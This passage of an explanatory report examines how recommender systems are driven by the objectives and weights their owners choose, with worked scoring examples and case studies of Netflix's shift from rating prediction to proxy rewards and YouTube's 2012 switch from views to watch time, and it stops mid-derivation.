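# Choosing What Recommendation Systems Optimize, and How Much Control It Gives Platform Owners

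## How a platform's objective decides what people see

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees. Recommenders produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, while social media companies mostly waited until the 2010s, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By the 2010s, social media users had far more posts in their feeds than they had time to view. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking its feed, people were missing 70% of the posts in it.

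A recommender chooses items to maximize some quantity, called its objective, such as clicks, minutes watched, or a mixture of many such measures. Employees set the objective, and the software uses it to select items for every user on every visit, so nobody at the company decides that a particular person will see a particular video. The cases of Netflix, YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X all raise the question of how far an owner can steer what people see by choosing the objective, and answering it requires some knowledge of how recommenders work.

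### From the whole stock to one screen

Companies keep many details secret, but the systems they have described closely resemble one another. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual sequence of steps, pieced together from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove prohibited items from the pool or mark them to be ranked lower later.

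The system then gathers candidates. Running a large prediction model on every item at every visit would take far too long, so a faster, cruder method first narrows perhaps billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand, the range that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives as typical. Where users follow other accounts, the candidates may be mostly recent posts from those accounts. Netflix users don't follow accounts, so there a smaller model can do a rough version of the later ranking. The company's aims already influence which items get through at this stage. Industrial systems often run several retrieval methods side by side, each serving a different aim, and give each a quota of places, as *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes. An item that no method retrieves never gets a score, so later stages cannot recommend it.

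For each candidate, the recommender then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. The documentation that X (2026), formerly Twitter, released with its code lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post and blocking its author. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement. Someone who watches half a minute of a cooking video and then likes it has engaged with it twice, the first time without intending to signal anything.

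The prediction models learn from past records of which user saw which item, in what circumstances, and whether the user then took the action being predicted, called the training target. Narayanan explains that a model essentially finds how similar people behaved towards similar posts. Individual predictions are weak. People engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and slightly more than 5% on TikTok. The models are accurate in aggregate, at finding what will appeal to many people or to a small group with a shared taste.

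To rank items, the recommender needs a formula that combines the fifteen probabilities predicted for each item into one number. Some platforms call this formula the value model. It is also needed because encouraging one action can reduce another. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) gives the example of a service that loses follows by promoting purchases.

The last step puts the scored items into their final order. The value model usually scores each item by itself, so the ten highest-scoring posts may all be about the same quarrel. To add variety, Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from one author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos can appear in a stretch of the list. X lowers the scores of authors who come up repeatedly, then sorts the posts and takes the top of the list. It also filters out posts the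 user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts before scoring, and deleted posts, spam and violence after selection. The filter after selection is an example of an override, a rule or manual action that promotes, demotes or removes an item regardless of its ranking score.

### The formula, and two posts that swap places

In its bare form the value model is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (predicted probability of an action × weight of that action)

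The sum has a term for each action the recommender predicts. A weight is a number that sets how much a predicted action counts. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, get negative weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) point out in *Choosing the Right Weights* that some terms are expected amounts instead of probabilities, such as the number of seconds a user is expected to watch. The weight on seconds therefore also helps determine how many seconds of watching count as much as a tap.

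Suppose two posts are candidates for a user's feed: a friend's photograph of her new garden and a neighbour's complaint about parking charges. The numbers here are invented. A like has weight 1 and a share has weight 2. A comment starts at 1, and then somebody at the company raises it to 5.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
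| Garden photograph | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Parking complaint | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

At first the photograph scores 0.008 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.011 and the complaint scores 0.002 × 1 + 0.004 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.008, so the photograph comes first. Raising the weight on comments from 1 to 5 puts the complaint first, with 0.024 against 0.015, even though the posts, the user and the predictions about her are the same.

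The two posts tie when the comment weight is exactly 2. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.9 would not change their order, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 would reverse it. In general, one post ranks above another when the sum of weight × (its probability minus the other post's probability) is positive. Only the ratios among the weights matter, so doubling all of them would leave every feed unchanged.

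Rare actions can strongly affect a post's score if their weights are large. Suppose one viewer in 2,000 would report the parking complaint, almost nobody would report the photograph, and a report has weight −20. The complaint loses 0.0005 × 20 = 0.010, so its score falls to 0.014, just behind the photograph again.

The arithmetic above leaves out that a real change of weight affects every such pair in every feed at once, and that people who post for an audience soon adapt to it. Real formulas are also longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms and reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Many of these concern an item's quality regardless of who sees it, such as the likelihood that it is spam. But the weighted sum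 is the core, and it is easy to alter. Twitter released its code in 2023 without the weights and had to publish them separately. According to Narayanan's note on the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the company stores the weights apart from the code because it adjusts them so often.

### Three levels of objective

The statement "The platform maximizes engagement" is ambiguous because a company chooses objectives at more than one level. Senior management usually sets the top-level objective, the company metric, which executives use to judge the product as a whole. It may be revenue, the number of daily users, or retention, which means whether users come back, or subscribers keep paying, over a later period. Product and ranking teams set the value model one level down, and the engineers who build the prediction models set the training targets below that.

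Companies link the company metric to the value model through a good deal of A/B testing, in which a random group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the measures used to decide whether to launch a feature from the goals of a whole team. Launch decisions typically follow a week or two of testing, while team goals run over six to twelve months and are measured against users who received none of the new features. Teams may also set guardrails, which limit how far a change may lower another measure the company cares about.

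Milli and colleagues report that employees usually choose the weights, drawing on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. But *ACT* (2025) describes software that searches for the weights within guardrails and can repeat the search daily, and *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a method at Pinterest for choosing them separately for each request.

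Engineers choose training targets partly for technical reasons, because frequent actions supply more data and more data makes a better model. The choice also limits what the value model can take into account, since it can put a weight only on something the system predicts. Any weights used in training are separate from the weights in the value model. In the system that *ReAlign* (2026) presents, software learns how to balance the prediction tasks during training, while people set by hand the "business importance" of each prediction for ranking.

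A company that wants less clickbait (items whose titles promise more than they deliver) can therefore act in several places. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists three: engineers can add clickbait to what the models learn during training, managers can favour launches that reduce it, or the system can lower the rank of suspect items or remove them as it serves the feed. Different people make these decisions, and the decisions may conflict.

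No one knows precisely how the levels connect, either. Ideally a platform would find the weights that produce the most retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do this. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can test only a small share of the possible combinations of weights. Records of ordinary use are plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ in other ways from people who do not, and statistical corrections cannot credibly remove all of those differences. The weights are therefore partly an informed guess about what will improve the company metric.

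### Proxies

A recommender has to guess whether showing a post tonight will help keep a user on the platform next spring, because it can't observe the result in time to act on it. Narayanan points out that high-level goals in general, from advertising revenue to civic aims, are not much use in deciding what to show one person at one moment. Engagement is useful for this because feedback arrives for every post. It serves as a proxy, a measurable substitute for an outcome that nobody can measure directly or soon enough, much as schools use test marks to stand for learning.

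Once a school uses marks to decide who moves up a year, teachers start to teach to the test, and marks can rise while understanding does not. Stray and colleagues use this example to show how a measure changes its meaning when important decisions depend on it. Proxy drift is the widening gap between a proxy and the outcome it stands for once somebody optimizes the proxy. Clickbait is an early example among recommenders, because systems that ranked items by the likelihood of a click rewarded whoever wrote the most tempting title.

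A proxy can differ from the outcome it stands for even before any drift. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or click on it only to find out what it is. If a survey then asked whether she wanted more posts like it, her stated preference might well be no. Short-term and long-term effects can also differ. Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year, so a company that looked only at the first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

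### What would count as control

There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to order a hundred posts, and a large platform chooses a new order for each user many times a day. This report examines the claim that, because nobody can inspect billions of individual rankings, choosing the metric is the main control left to a platform's owners.

Stray and colleagues, who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, write that the people who define metrics have considerable influence over what a recommender does. Edelson and colleagues reviewed dozens of documents, including patents and leaked designs. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (2025), Edelson concludes that what a feed shows depends heavily on its goals and on the choices designers make to reach them.

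Narayanan takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their recommenders, because those effects emerge from millions of people and the software responding to each other, and because the engineers have left themselves "so few knobs". In his simulation of a post spreading through a network, making each user 10% less likely to see the post barely changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely reduced it tenfold. Testing the smaller change first would not have revealed what the larger one would do.

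The two sides are partly talking about different things. Edelson's point is about what appears in the feed, and Narayanan's is about how that then affects users, the people who post and public life. An owner could have a lot of control over the feed but very little over those effects. The word "main" in the claim is also debatable, since owners have overrides too.

Control here therefore means more than the power to change a number. Owners control an outcome to the extent that they can say in advance what they want, choose an objective that brings it about without large effects they did not want, and find out and put things right when the choice was a bad one. It comes in degrees, and speed is part of it. Four questions bring out how much of it a company had in a given case:

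1. Did the measured quantity move as planned?
2. What else moved?
3. Who noticed, and how?
4. How long did correction take, and who decided it?

Control requires at least a yes to the first question, but even then the outcome that the proxy stands for may not have moved. The second question covers the other measures a company tracks and things it doesn't track, such as what people choose to post.

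The third matters because companies can detect some problems much better than others. An A/B test will show within days if a change makes people open the app less. If users decide over six months that the app does them no good, the company will struggle to tell which of the many changes made in that time was responsible, unless it happened to run a test for that long. Narayanan argues that such tests can't detect harm to a whole society, because it also affects the users in the comparison group. The first person to notice these slow or society-wide effects may be someone outside the company, or an employee whose job isn't to monitor its metrics.

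For the fourth question, time is counted from when the company puts the objective into service, whether or not anyone has complained. Editing a weight is quick, but working out what to replace it with takes longer. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues estimated in their 2021 paper that the cycle of researching users, designing a new metric, labelling examples and training a model takes months, if not years. Meanwhile, the old objective continues to rank the feed unless someone with the authority to suspend it does so.

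## Netflix: from predicting star ratings to keeping subscribers

Netflix earns most of its money from monthly subscriptions, so its company metric has long been retention, but its recommender has optimized proxies for retention. The company began by renting DVDs by post, and in 2000 it introduced Cinematch, which used members' ratings of films to predict how much they would like other films. Retention takes years to move, according to *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization*, by a former vice-president of product who writes as Gib. Managers therefore tracked the percentage of new members who rated at least 50 films in their first two months, on the theory that people who rated a lot valued the recommendations they got in return. Netflix judged the algorithm itself by how far its predicted ratings were from the real ones.

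### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone outside the company who could cut the prediction error of its Cinematch algorithm by 10%. Only one Netflix engineer was working on the algorithm at the time, according to Gib. Contestants received about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 members had given to some 18,000 films, but about 99% of the possible member-film pairs had no rating, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). Teams had to predict further ratings that Netflix kept secret.

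Netflix scored them by root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings )

Suppose a member gives three films 5, 3 and 1 stars, and the system predicted 4, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2 stars. Their squares are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 1.29. If each prediction had been off by one star, the errors would still add up to three stars, but the RMSE would be only 1, because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total.

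Predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the contest, and the prize required 0.8572. In September 2009 Netflix awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of several teams, which had reached 0.8567. A rival team had achieved the same score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later. Three years of work by thousands of teams had reduced the typical error by slightly less than a tenth of a star.

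Netflix used only part of this work. After the first year, the leading team had cut the error by 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms that took more than 2,000 hours to build. Amatriain, then a Netflix employee, says in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the company took the best two. Blended together, these had an error of 0.88, achieving about three-quarters of the improvement that eventually won the prize. Netflix used both in its live service after engineers reworked them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to adapt as members added new ones.

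The winning entry blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. There may also have been little accuracy left to gain, because unsystematic variation in people's ratings limits how well any system can predict them. Amatriain reports that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold.

### Why accuracy stopped being the goal

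By 2009 Netflix also had less need for predicted ratings, because it had begun streaming films in 2007. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that in the DVD business, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. Streaming let the company record what people watched, on what device and at what time of day, and which recommendations they passed over.

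RMSE also has a weakness as a guide to ranking, because it counts every rating equally. A system can lower its RMSE by correctly predicting one star instead of two for a film it would never recommend, but this does not change what anyone sees. The top few titles matter most. Netflix's consumer research suggested that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Yehuda Koren, one of the eventual winners, did argue in 2007 that even a 1% lower RMSE noticeably changed a member's top ten, although the new list is not necessarily better.

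Netflix came to use predicted ratings as one input among many. In Amatriain's deliberately simple version of the later approach, each title's score is a weighted sum of its popularity and the member's predicted rating. Software learns the two weights from past records. The aim is to list first the titles that a member is most likely to play and enjoy.

The managers' proxy, the share of new members rating 50 films, was also an imperfect measure of recommendation quality. Netflix had built a page called the Ratings Wizard, where members could rate one film after another while they waited for their DVDs, and Gib describes it as critical in raising the figure. But the page could increase the number of ratings without making members value the recommendations more. The figure's dip in 2011 didn't show that recommendations had got worse either, because most members were then streaming and Netflix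 no longer needed so many ratings.

### Judging recommenders by viewing and cancellations

According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, Netflix used A/B tests to choose between versions of the recommender. It typically tested five to ten versions at once, each on a separate group of members. After two to six months, analysts compared how much each group had used the part of the service that changed, how much they had watched overall, and how many had cancelled.

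Several times a year, a variant did better on all of these measures. More often, total viewing rose without a detectable effect on retention, or one row of titles took viewing from another. Sometimes retention appeared to rise although viewing had not. Staff suspected chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. In effect, Netflix was using viewing, its proxy for retention, to check its measurements of retention itself.

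Netflix relied on viewing because it had found that improvements in viewing time correlated strongly with improvements in retention. It was harder to decide how to count viewing. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that total hours gave far too much credit to series with many seasons, while counting distinct titles probably favoured films too much. They could not use the time a member takes to start watching, because a shorter time might mean that the suggestions were better or that the page gave members too little information to reject a poor one.

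Staff could not rely on their own judgement. When people compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*, they tended to prefer the one that looked more relevant, which included the original British series. But the other list, which favoured popular titles more, did better in the test. One of the two authors could not tell which of two rankings made for him was better.

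Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, or about $15 for each of its 65 million members at the time. Over years of development, churn (the share of subscribers lost each month) had fallen by several percentage points, to the low single digits. Subscribers who stay longer pay more in total, and the company has to recruit fewer replacements. However, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt published no calculation, and the figure depends on how much of the fall in churn they credit to recommendations rather than to other changes in those years.

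### Why retention makes a poor training target

In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, a post on the company's engineering blog, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call optimizing for retention alone impractical. That approach, which might seem simplest, would train the recommender by rewarding whatever it showed to people who stayed.

Retention data is sparse and slow to arrive. A subscriber pays once a month, whereas the homepage in 2015 held about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each and could change at every visit. Several people may also share an account. One renewal therefore gives almost no information about whether Netflix was right to show a particular video to one of them.

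Many cancellations also have nothing to do with the recommender. Much of Netflix's churn in 2015 came from failed payments, and people may leave because they are short of money or have finished the one series they wanted. Most subscribers would renew even without better recommendations. An improvement may please them, but it can raise retention only among members who were, in Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's phrase, "on the fence".

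Tests average over many people, which helps, but they need a great many. If a share p of members stays and each of two cells has n members, chance alone produces differences between the cells with a typical size, called the standard error, of

√( 2p(1 − p) / n )

With p at 50% and n at 2 million, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points. A real difference of 0.1 points is two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance, which agrees with Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's figure of about 2 million members per cell. Detecting a difference half as large would take 8 million per cell. If 98% of members stay, detecting the same 0.1 points takes only about 160,000 per cell, but retention then has much less room to rise. These sample sizes are for comparing two finished recommenders, while training one involves judging millions of separate recommendations.

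### Proxy rewards

Netflix therefore trains its recommender on a proxy reward, a number calculated from what a member does with each recommended title. Tang, Pan and colleagues presented this work in the 2023 conference paper *Reward innovation for long-term member satisfaction*, and the 2024 post explains the method. The method treats recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, in which the system chooses titles to show in a given situation, observes only the member's reaction to those titles, and learns which choices earn the highest reward.

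The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays the title and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues warn that optimizing too heavily for this reward can promote clickbait. They prefer a reward based on several actions, such as playing a title, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Some of those actions come weeks later or never, and waiting for them would leave the recommender out of date, especially on new titles. A second model therefore predicts the missing ones.

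Suppose a play is worth 1, a thumbs-up 2 and finishing a series 3 (these values are invented). A member watches the first episode tonight. The second model predicts a 40% chance that she will finish the series and a 10% chance that she will give it a thumbs-up, so tonight's estimated reward is 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.4. If she finishes the series three weeks later and the chance of a thumbs-up has risen to 20%, the estimate becomes 1 + 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.4. The recommender can learn from the first estimate immediately and from the more accurate one later.

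These numbers work much like the weights in a value model, but they apply during training instead of when the model ranks titles. A recent example is *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. It reads a written summary of what a member has watched. During training, examples with a high reward count for more. Separate models assign higher rewards to viewing that tends to precede a return to the service, exploration of more of the catalogue, or sustained use. Other rewards shift the balance between films, series, games, live events and podcasts to meet business objectives. A manager who wants games to appear more often can therefore use the same training process that is meant to serve members' satisfaction.

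Pan and colleagues report that, with proxy rewards, an improved model often scores better on historical data but brings members no benefit, or even harms them, in an A/B test. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues had already found in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021) that even very large gains on historical data did not always carry over to real members, and that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, could make the mismatch worse.

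Historical data is part of the cause, since it contains reactions only to what the old recommender showed. But Pan and colleagues think the usual cause is a reward that does not fully match long-term satisfaction. A model that is better at earning that reward will then also be better at earning it in ways that don't help members. This is a form of proxy drift that Netflix can catch before launch.

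Their remedy is to keep the improved model and change the reward. Engineers form a hypothesis about which actions reflect satisfaction, write a new reward, retrain the model and run another A/B test. Netflix adopts the model only if members respond well. But the test relies heavily on viewing, so Netflix is partly using one proxy for satisfaction to correct another.

### What recommendations cause

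Both the reward and the tests can overstate the recommender's effect by counting plays that would have happened anyway. Netflix says its recommender influences about 80% of the hours people watch, but someone who clicks on a famous series on the homepage might otherwise have searched for it.

Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, estimate what Netflix would lose if an item disappeared and the recommender put its next choice there instead. They use the fact that Netflix deliberately varies some of its choices at random and records how likely each one was. By giving unlikely choices more weight, they can correct for the extra attention that favoured items receive. For a row of titles on the homepage, they multiply two quantities:

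added value = (gain in engagement when the row is eligible to appear) × (probability that it is eligible)

In a hypothetical example, a row of Danish crime dramas that is eligible on 5% of homepages and adds two minutes of viewing has the same value as a broader row that is eligible on 50% and adds 12 seconds. The team compared its estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix actually removed rows, and the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the results. In a separate case, monitoring of this kind detected a sudden dip for one title while similar titles held steady, which was caused by a fault in how the system assigned the positive examples it learned from. The method is good at detecting such errors, but for these rows it measures lost engagement and cannot show whether that engagement was worthwhile.

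*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on the recommender as a whole, covering 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement released during the period, including new reward weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. The improvements raised hours watched by 0.37%, days with at least one play by 0.21% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%.

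*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), an earlier paper by Aridor and several of the same colleagues, used a model to estimate that members would watch on 4% fewer days if Netflix returned to matrix factorization, one of the two methods it had taken from the prize. Two months of routine changes therefore produced about a twentieth of the modern system's advantage over matrix factorization.

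Recommendations also shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, and viewing did too, although none of the changes had been designed to do that. The standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor says that research on other streaming services links more varied viewing with long-run satisfaction, so the shift was probably a welcome side effect.

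The evidence on quality is less clear. Members watched more titles for at least half an hour, but these titles made up a slightly smaller share of everything they started, as did titles with a thumbs-up. Members may have been less keen on the extra titles they played, but further analysis could not determine whether these were better or worse matches. Aridor and colleagues also point out that the measures in their study are not the core ones Netflix optimizes for, so the gains in viewing do not show that retention improved.

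### The advertising tier

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that increasing revenue was nearly the same as increasing the value members got, because all of Netflix's revenue came from subscriptions that people could easily cancel. That has been less true since late 2022, when Netflix introduced a cheaper subscription with advertisements. An extra hour watched on that plan can bring in advertising revenue even if it doesn't make the viewer more likely to stay subscribed.

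Little public evidence suggests that this has changed how Netflix ranks titles. *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* (Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) still states the goal as maximizing "subscription value". Pan and colleagues say clicks may be a reasonable reward for choosing advertisements, but that is a separate task from choosing films. Li and colleagues list retention and the mix of content types among GenRec's aims, but not advertising income. However, outsiders would struggle to detect a change in the reward, because Netflix doesn't publish the numbers in it.

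### How much control Netflix had

Prediction error fell by the 10% that Netflix had asked for, and later work on the recommender increased viewing. The effect on retention is less certain, and the gains from each change are now tiny. GenRec improved Netflix's main test measure by 0.006% in a four-week trial on about a tenth of its traffic. The gain was statistically significant, but a fault that lowered the measure by the same amount could easily go unnoticed in a smaller trial.

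Netflix can see many of the side effects, such as the shift towards less popular titles, because it records what everyone watches. It has more trouble measuring effects that spread beyond the people in a test. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wanted to know whether happier members recruited their friends, but could make only rough and unreliable estimates by comparing countries. Netflix also can't easily tell from its records whether a subscriber who renews every month regrets many of the evenings they spend watching.

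Netflix's own staff noticed the shortcomings of rating accuracy through streaming data and those of the proxy rewards through A/B tests. Almost everything known about these episodes comes from people who worked there, so any problems they missed or preferred not to publish would not be in the record.

Netflix has corrected what its recommender optimizes at very different speeds. It introduced Cinematch in 2000 and had moved on from rating prediction as its main aim by the end of the prize in 2009, about nine years later. For much of that time, though, ratings were the best evidence available, and there is no sign that pursuing them harmed anyone. Netflix can stop using a faulty proxy reward within a single test, before most members encounter it, but the replacement needs its own test, which in 2015 took another two to six months. Netflix made each of these decisions itself, and no regulator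 or public campaign forced it to.

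## YouTube in 2012: from clicks to watch time

Most people watch YouTube without paying, so they have no subscription to cancel when its recommendations disappoint them. In 2011 the company measured its success by views, the number of times people clicked on a video and it began to play. It was still publicizing this measure in January 2012, when it announced that it had reached 4 billion views a day (YouTube, 2012). Its recommender was also designed to maximize views. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who took over search and recommendations in early 2011, told the journalist Tandon that YouTube launched a machine-learning system with this objective that year.

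### What maximizing views produced

Views rose a lot, and the team was happy until it looked at whole sessions (everything one person watched during a visit). Some sessions with more views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In one, a user searched for a boxing match. The thumbnail of the top result (the small still image that advertises a video) made it look like the fight itself, but the video showed someone talking about the fight, and the user gave up on it within about a minute. He clicked on four videos before he found the fight, and the system counted each one as a success.

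A recommender that showed viewers the fight immediately would have received one view instead of five. The objective therefore rewarded the system for recommending videos that delayed viewers from finding what they wanted, and rewarded uploaders for making those videos. Goodrow compared machine learning to a rocket booster, which speeds up a product in whatever direction the company has pointed it.

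YouTube could not detect the mistake from its company metric, because that metric was also views. Netflix would have compared hours watched and cancellations before adopting a system like this one. At YouTube, the system would have done well in a test judged by views.

### The argument for watch time

In September 2011, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that YouTube aim to increase watch time, other things being equal. The essay *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* retells the story from *Measure What Matters*, a management book by the investor John Doerr. Goodrow took six months to win the argument, then launched a recommender optimized for watch time, building on the work of Jim McFadden, an engineer in Google's research group.

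Goodrow argued that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be getting more value from it. Watch time is a better proxy for value than views because it distinguishes the real fight from the man talking about it, but people can also spend longer on something than they later think it deserved. The obstacle inside the company was that everybody had been working to raise views, and he was proposing to lower them on purpose.

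In March 2012, YouTube told video makers that time watched would now matter most in choosing the suggestions beside the player and on the homepage, though clicks would still count. In the blog post announcing the change, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube compared the existing system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. The change took effect on 15 March.

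In August, a post by Eric Meyerson, who ran YouTube's marketing to creators, described a broader objective. YouTube now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on the videos watched afterwards. On 12 October, YouTube also began using watch time to rank search results. It summed up its search experiments as "less clicking, more watching". Until then, hits and likes had largely determined a video's place in the results, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012).

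### What happened to views and viewing

Views fell by about 20% in a single day. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow recalled wavering between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising significantly. He told Tandon the rise was the second-largest increase in watch time YouTube had ever had, after the one that followed its move to Google's search system.

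The change was meant to reduce views somewhat, since a viewer who finds the fight on the first try clicks less. Business Insider also reports that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. This is weaker evidence, because YouTube made other changes during that year, and removing many very short views raises the average even if nobody watches for longer.

The rise in watch time shows that the recommender could increase what it was now optimizing, but not that viewers were better off. For that, YouTube mostly relied on the assumption behind the change. Its August post took more viewing as a signal that people were happier with what they found. Goodrow also reported that most of the videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear, which is one improvement that doesn't depend on this assumption.

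### How creators responded

The makers of those videos noticed quickly, because their advertising income fell with their views. Some called YouTube to report that something was broken. One man, whose videos Goodrow describes as misleading, told him that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage. Popular creators, and those whose videos people watched to the end, kept their views.

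YouTube wanted creators to adapt, so about a week after announcing the change, it offered its partners a downloadable report on how long people watched each video, which it introduced in *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012). On 19 March the marketing agency Bounteous published *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012), which advised clients that total seconds watched mattered, not the percentage of the video.

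By August, creators had told YouTube about two opposite tactics. Some were making shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others were making longer videos to collect more minutes. YouTube discouraged both, pointing out that a high percentage watched did not help if the viewer then left the site, and that a longer video might lose its audience halfway through. Creators still had a reason to make longer videos if they could hold viewers for ten minutes instead of five.

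Five years later, publishers were still studying YouTube's objective so they could make videos that suited it. In *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), Matt Gielen, who ran an agency for video makers, turned a technical paper that Google engineers had written for other engineers into advice about what to upload. He told his readers that videos suited to the platform would earn more views and revenue.

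### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, a senior YouTube executive, turned watch time into a company-wide target of one billion hours a day by the end of 2016. Doerr's book dates the goal to 2012, but Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates it to 2013. The book describes the target as a tenfold increase, but YouTube's own figure in August 2012 was just over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, which would make it a seven- or eightfold increase.

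The number was largely arbitrary, according to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's chapter. Mehrotra made it sound attainable by pointing out that it was less than 20% of the time people spent watching television. The team sometimes gave up watch time to offer better videos, but it always calculated beforehand how much it would lose.

YouTube reached the target in October 2016, and Goodrow announced it publicly the following February in *You know what's cool?*. In the year before that, the team had made around 150 small changes, each worth about 0.2%. Fully compounded, those gains would total about 35%. But a source had told Business Insider in July 2015 that daily viewing was just above 500 million hours, which would mean it roughly doubled in the 15 months before YouTube met the target.

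Much of the growth came from a larger audience. Tandon's article reports that hours watched rose 60% in a year and the number of people watching each day rose 40%. If both figures refer to the same year, each daily viewer was watching about 14% longer (1.60 / 1.40 = 1.14). The recommender may also have helped attract the new viewers, but so did the spread of smartphones, on which viewing time doubled in a year. Reaching a billion hours is therefore poor evidence of how much the choice of objective achieved by itself.

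### Turning minutes into a training target

The paper Gielen studied, *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* by Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), describes one neural network for gathering candidate videos and another for ranking them. The ranking network uses hundreds of facts about the user and the video, such as how many videos the user has watched from the same channel. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary for engineers, the ranking network is meant to predict expected watch time.

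The network learns from impressions, which are occasions when YouTube showed someone a video's thumbnail. Each impression is recorded with whether the person clicked and, if so, how many minutes they watched. Ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, would use these records to estimate p, the probability of a click. Covington and colleagues changed it by weighting each clicked impression by the minutes watched and giving each unclicked impression a weight of 1. A click that leads to 12 minutes of viewing then counts as much as 12 clicks that lead to one minute each.

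To see what this does, take N impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must give them all the same p. Suppose k of them led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Training chooses the p that maximizes

(Σ Tᵢ) × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (Σ Tᵢ) / p = (N − k) / (1 − p), which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k)

The left side is the odds. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by N gives

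odds = E[T] / (1 − k/N)

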